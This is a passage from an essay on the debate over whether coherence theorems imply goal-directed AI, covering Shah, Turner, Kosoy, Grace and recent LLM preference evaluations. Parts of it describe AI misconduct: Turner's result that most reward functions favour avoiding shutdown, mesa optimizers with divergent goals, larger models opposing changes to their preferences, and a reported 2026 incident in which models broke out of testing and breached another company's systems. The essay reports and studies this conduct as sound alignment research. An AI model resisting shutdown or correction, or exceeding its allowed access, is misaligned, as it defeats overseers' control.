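Shah replied that he had proposed a similar account of goal-directedness himself, but he thought it proved too much to serve as an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives, he said, have no better way to model their laptops than to assume the laptops want something, yet they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good counterexample to the version of the account that depends on what the observer knows. It is much weaker against the version based on the shortest program, because the length of that program doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge. Otherwise Shah thought Fernandez's post was compatible with his own. He had wanted people to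 base their arguments on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximization, and Fernandez had done so.

One reader liked the definition but doubted that it would help in practice to tell whether a proposed AI might deceive people and later turn on them. To find out whether a utility maximizer is the best model of the AI, you would have to work out how the AI behaves and compare that with what various maximizers would do. By then you could probably tell directly whether the AI might deceive people.

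### Most reward functions

Alex Turner considered a different assumption, that the agent has a typical reward function. His theorem, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), is about Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and what happens next depends only on its current state and action. Each state has a reward. Turner asked what an agent with an optimal policy would do if the rewards were drawn at random.

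Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and reach any one of nine other final states. If it cares about its average reward over a very long time, only the final state matters. If the rewards for the ten final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal in 90% of cases, although none of the reward functions includes a term for survival.

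Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a more general form of the result, based on symmetries in the environment. In the example, if a reward function makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping the reward for that state with the reward for any of the other nine produces a function that makes staying on optimal. There are nine such swaps, so the functions that favor staying on outnumber the others nine to one. In environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available and, for an agent that maximizes average reward, to head for larger sets of possible final states.

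The twitching robot doesn't contradict this. Turner agreed that twitching, or doing nothing, is optimal for some reward functions, but the theorem is only that most reward functions aren't like that. An earlier MIRI paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares excluded the robot more directly. Its result assumes that extra resources let the agent achieve strictly higher utility, and nothing the robot could acquire would raise its utility.

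Turner's first version of the result describes optimal policies for random rewards, whereas people choose rewards for a purpose and train systems that are far from optimal. Turner acknowledged that someone could object to the random draw, but he didn't think it mattered much because the result is still very informative about the pressures that optimization creates. Another chapter of his thesis extends the theory to learned policies.

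The more important condition for Shah's argument is that rewards are assigned to states. Suppose instead that every possible history of actions and observations gets its own random utility, and that the agent always has the same actions available and knows exactly what each would lead to. Every sequence of actions then produces a different history, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal agent in effect carries out a random sequence of movements. Because each history counts separately, even if many others end in the same place, the agent has no reason to stay on unless being off removes some of the histories it could otherwise choose. Daniel Filan, a colleague of Shah's at Berkeley, asked how likely a random utility maximizer is to be goal-directed. Shah answered that the probability is "astronomically low" if each trajectory gets a random value and actions are as fine-grained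 as human muscle control.

So Turner's theorem gives a good reason to expect power-seeking from an agent that already cares about states of the world. It can't show that an agent will care about them, and the VNM theorem doesn't show this either.

### Filan, Kosoy and a change of mind

In the winter of 2019–20, LessWrong's users reviewed and voted on the site's best posts of 2018. Shah's post came twelfth of 75 in the *2018 Review* results, and fifth among the posts about AI. Only 59 people voted, and two or three of them could have moved a post about ten places, so the written reviews are more informative than the rank.

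Filan said he was among those who worry a great deal about goal-directedness, but he still endorsed the post. He said it limited the arguments that people like him could validly make. He couldn't think of compelling responses from his own side, though he believed they existed. He objected to the title because he counted the claim that nobody can agree to hand over unlimited dollars for nothing as a coherence argument, and he thought it implied some goal-direction. Shah replied that no theorem shows this. He said he might give someone all his money because he values their happiness, or because he thinks they share his aims and will spend it better.

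Filan also guessed that in practice people would probably not build systems that resist every change to their goals, but that without specific effort to prevent it, they would end up with systems that resist most changes. He thought there was probably also a "basin" of goal-directedness, so that a system with a little of it tends to acquire more. Shah was less sure. He thought this was unlikely at low levels of intelligence and plausible at higher ones.

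Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, wrote the most critical review. She accepted the core argument but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who in her view was making only the modest claim about agents that already have goals. She also didn't think this claim was very informative about such agents. She concluded that VNM was the wrong setting for studying goals and that researchers should look for a better one.

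Her main disagreement was about what to build. Goal-directed AI is the main source of danger, but she argued that it is also the most straightforward protection. In her view, somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI, and defending against it may require sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, perhaps including drastic changes to it. She considered producing such plans to be goal-directed behavior almost by definition.

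Shah answered that a system can plan without having goals of its own. Google Maps, for example, finds routes for people to drive and doesn't try to acquire anything. Kosoy thought the example irrelevant, because people give Google Maps its model of the world, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own. She argued that any sufficiently good model of the world implies that resources and the like are useful. She also saw little safety in having a human carry out the plan, because a human who couldn't understand it would just be an extension of the AI, and one who could might as well let the AI carry it out.

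Kosoy's argument about defense gives people a reason to want goal-directed AI, but it doesn't show that intelligence implies goals. Her reply about Google Maps comes closer to showing this, but a system can represent that resources are useful without acting to get them, as Shah's brilliant predictor could. Whether such a system could compete with one that acts on that information is again Krueger's question of degree.

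Shah told Kosoy that he didn't think safety researchers should dispense with goal-directedness altogether, and wasn't sure he had ever thought so. When he wrote his posts, he didn't think that scaling up deep reinforcement learning (which uses large neural networks) would be enough to produce AI of human-level generality. He now thought this was more likely. He also considered it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that deep reinforcement learning would lead to strongly goal-directed systems, so he was more inclined than before to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed.

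He had explained much of the reasoning in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Suppose a training process searches through possible programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. It will first find rules of thumb, such as taking the center square or blocking two in a row. If it searches long enough, it may find minimax, which is itself a search. The training process has then produced another optimizer, which researchers call a mesa optimizer, and its goal can differ from the one its designers trained it for. Shah thought that training on a huge variety of tasks would favor such programs, because the training method is slow and crude. He gave a 30–40% chance that roughly current techniques would produce artificial general intelligence within two decades and, if they did, about a 70% chance that it would be a mesa optimizer.

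He expected that system to be a mishmash of heuristics that point in a common direction, rather than a classic utility maximizer with its goal separate from its intelligence. He compared it to humans, who change their goals fairly often and pursue convergent instrumental subgoals only half-heartedly. Shah admitted that he had no strong argument for giving this view much weight, and that a human with enough power would be dangerous too. He mainly took the view as a reason to be less confident in the existing arguments for risk.

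### The review of January 2020

On January 28, 2020, Shah published his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which links to more than 300 articles. By default, the review describes other people's views in terms they would accept, with Shah's own additions in italics. The passage on goal-directedness is therefore meant primarily to describe the debate, although one of the positions in it is his.

Shah begins the passage with the older argument from coherence to danger. He cites work on agents with random utility functions, evidently Turner's, as giving "suggestive" results that such agents seek control over their future. But he says that an AI doesn't mathematically have to have a utility function, except in a vacuous sense. In the summary at the top of the review, he adds that the assumption of goal-directedness rests on intuitions and conceptual arguments, which he describes as "still quite strong."

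Later in the review, Shah gives a broader argument that doesn't rely on a theorem about preferences, and he reports that safety researchers generally agree with it. The argument is that nothing requires superhuman agents to treat humans well, just as nothing requires humans to treat gorillas well. People should therefore have a good technical reason to expect good treatment before they build such agents, and they don't have one yet. Shah accepts that there are reasons to think people will build goal-directed agents by default, but he says that other routes exist and are worth exploring and developing for the sake of safety. The review then turns to Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services.

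## 2021 to 2026: pressure toward coherence and tests on trained models

Shah had shown that coherence arguments don't prove that an intelligent system has goals. In March 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that they still make goals more likely.

She pointed out that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while people who worry about AI want to know what will probably happen. Even if coherence never rules a behavior out, it could make some behaviors much more common than others.

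Grace also thinks an agent can look coherent without being coherent. For example, two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple is just enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, if the twitching robot has actual preferences that conflict with its twitching, it has a reason to change.

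Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the original membership. The assistant may simply like that sequence of deals. If it wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant might notice this and correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to assistants that waste less.

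Grace offers some guesses about why such corrections would make an agent more goal-directed, and not just more consistent. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or about something unrelated like riding a dolphin. It will want roughly what it wanted before, but it will stop working against itself and so have more effect on the world. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things like money, points and clicks, so few of them should end up like the twitching robot.

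Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans are still inconsistent about the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. A creature that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays also has no internal reason to change, but its owner might have a reason to change it if it pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball that the owner had refused to buy for $13.

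### Ngo and Shah answer

In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's post, Richard Ngo replied that the main thing missing was an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility, rather than a better argument for coherence. If the definition refers only to behavior, any behavior satisfies it, as Shah had shown. Grace appeals to the agent's internal preferences instead. But her footnote suggests that a preference might be roughly a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which also defines it by behavior.

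Ngo compared expected utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more points is always good. It doesn't follow that real people, who also have health, have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that if doctors could use such a number to decide which patients to treat first, it would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage." Ngo agreed about the patients, but he thought that anyone who tried to build an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would understand livers less well, and that people who think about AI designs in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

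This objection weakens Grace's argument without refuting it. We don't need a general theory of preferences to tell that the couple in the car disagree. But we might not know what an internal conflict looks like in an unfamiliar AI.

Shah replied that Grace had misidentified what he was arguing against, which was the inference that a system must care about something if it is intelligent. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and he thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, cared about anything.

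Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, when outcomes sometimes influence an agent's decisions, and having them strongly, when the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. On her reading, the argument Shah was answering starts from the premise that superintelligent machines will have goals at least weakly, and coherence then gives them a reason to have goals strongly. Shah called this "basically right" and said that the premise was the weak part. Neither of them knew how strong the pressure toward stronger goals would be. Grace guessed that it disappears when an agent has no goals. It might become substantial once an agent is slightly goal-directed, or only when it is already close to fully goal-directed.

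The next month, AI Impacts published a summary that Shah approved. It describes some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness." Part of the dispute had been about the word "imply." Rob Bensinger of MIRI noted that it often means "make likely" in everyday English and suggested replacements including "entail," which is now in Shah's title.

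### Agents that can't compare everything

In February 2023 the post *There are no coherence theorems* challenged an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent will accept something worse by its own standards unless its choices fit a utility function. The post reviewed the theorems usually cited for this claim. The VNM theorem doesn't concern such losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict only what the agent believes. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had pointed readers to, also concerns losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

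The author doubts completeness in particular. Suppose someone offers you a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what philosophers call a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal utility, and then the egg with a dollar would have higher utility than the album.

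A trader could try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers you the album for both, then offers you the egg alone for the album. You might accept both trades and lose a dollar, though your preferences don't force you to. You can avoid the loss by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, you would then keep the album.

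The author argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. John Wentworth had earlier suggested trading only for something strictly better. That rule works here too, but an agent following it would refuse the album even if the next trade would return the egg plus two dollars.

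Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a stronger money-pump argument for completeness, which relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. One reply is that a prediction about AI would instead need the premise that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they have turned down. An agent with preferential gaps has a good reason not to ignore them.

Shah replied in the comments that he thought it was a mistake to say there are no coherence theorems, and he proved a small one: if an agent can name a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches can drain its money, then its preferences are transitive. He conceded that naming a price already assumes completeness. The author accepted the proof but pointed out that it doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah shared the doubts about completeness and considered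 them the same as his own point that no theorem requires an agent to have preferences. They agreed that an argument for AI risk also has to explain why the AI would have goals.

I don't need preferences between every pair of things to want some of them, however, and neither does an AI.

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses without having a utility function, but it can still be goal-directed, unlike the twitching robot. For example, someone who can't choose between the egg and the album may work hard to get either.

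### Consistent answers

Large language models let researchers look for coherence in trained systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." Each model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

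They then fitted a utility function that allows for some noise. Each outcome x has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

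Such a function predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the apples, bananas and cherries, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

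These are mainly stated preferences, and the design assumes some of what Shah had questioned. The prompt asks which "state of the world" the model would prefer, so the answers can't show whether the model would care about states of the world if nobody asked. A model that must answer A or B also can't express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers as a sign of completeness, but to detect a gap they would need to improve one option slightly and check whether the answer changes.

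A model can give consistent answers without seeking power. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't change with size. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Effort toward an assigned goal

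A model can give consistent answers and still put little effort into a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured that effort. Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

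Here R is the agent's average performance, R₀ is what random actions would achieve, and R* is the best that an agent with the same abilities could do. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17.4 cm. Its score is then 0.8. A weak model can score 1 if it does the best it can.

R* is hard to find. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks contain some error. The researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its error. To estimate R*, they simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured that accurately throughout the task. Other tasks ask for two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random changes to the model's actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages to distract it.

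Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached a full score. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

This measures effort toward a goal someone else assigned, so it can't show whether a model has goals of its own. It also differs from Shah's original test, which changes the rules of the game, because his tic-tac-toe lookup table would get a full score on this measure when playing the ordinary game.

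*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to that test, because it examines how an agent's behavior holds up when its environment changes. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect its behavior. We can therefore predict this agent's behavior fairly well, but not completely, by asking what would achieve the goal.

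### Training and the long term

In 2019 Shah doubted that episodic reinforcement learning would produce agents that care about anything beyond the current episode. The block-building results fit that doubt but hardly test it, since the tasks are short. Everitt and colleagues also left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these models often made up the environment's responses.

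To test how models weigh the long term, Mazeika and colleagues offered them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. The researchers take this to mean that such models give considerable weight to the future. But an agent that discounts this way at every date will change its mind as time passes, which a trader could exploit. The agent might prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, and then, a year later, take the $1,000 immediately. The hyperbolic curve also fit larger models better, so in this respect models seem to become more like humans as they grow, but not more coherent.

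Some theoretical work supports the idea that training pushes toward coherence. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study models that learn to predict actions from past records and then act by predicting which actions would accompany a good result. Roughly, such a model can choose a move that worked in the records only because of what somebody else did next. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining the model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduces this incoherence and increases the reward it obtains. This resembles the pressure from makers and training processes that Grace described. But incoherence here means a mismatch in how the model pursues a result, not a violation of the VNM axioms, and the model is given that result from the start.

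### Does training supply the missing premise?

In the second half of 2026, a critic, apparently Yudkowsky, returned to the subject in the comments on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He thought Shah's objection missed the point of the money pump. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go around in circles, and that evolution does the same to animals. Training would therefore eliminate any preference for histories in which an AI trades fruit in circles.

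In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems while working on a benchmark task, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) and iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. The critic cited this incident as evidence, arguing that AIs with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

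The incident fits poorly with Shah's early picture of trained agents that mostly repeat what has worked before, although he had moved away from that picture by the end of 2019. It is weaker evidence about goals that last beyond a task, because the models were pursuing the task they had been given. The critic's argument also depends on what the training rewards, since rewarding a robot for twitching in a particular pattern would reinforce the twitching.

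One commenter divided the argument for danger into two parts. The first is an explanation of why outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is the claim that if they do, a highly competent agent will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. The commenter took Shah's point to be only that the second part isn't enough without the first, and thought the critic had now supplied a good first part: people train AIs in ways that make outcomes matter to them. The commenter added that this was already happening, especially where an automatic check of the result determines the reward. But this is a fact about training, and nobody had derived it from coherence.

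Another commenter called Shah's title false and said it had misled many people, although the post makes a valid point. The commenter argued that current training roughly aims to maximize reward, which is enough to expect goal-directed behavior. A defender of the title replied that coherence usually means satisfying one's own preferences, whatever they are about. If "better" instead means better by some measure of future outcomes, goal-directedness follows, but the argument becomes partly circular.

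The commenter who divided the argument in two strongly expects powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he knows of no theorem that implies they must, and he thinks the lack of one leaves an important opportunity for technical alignment work.
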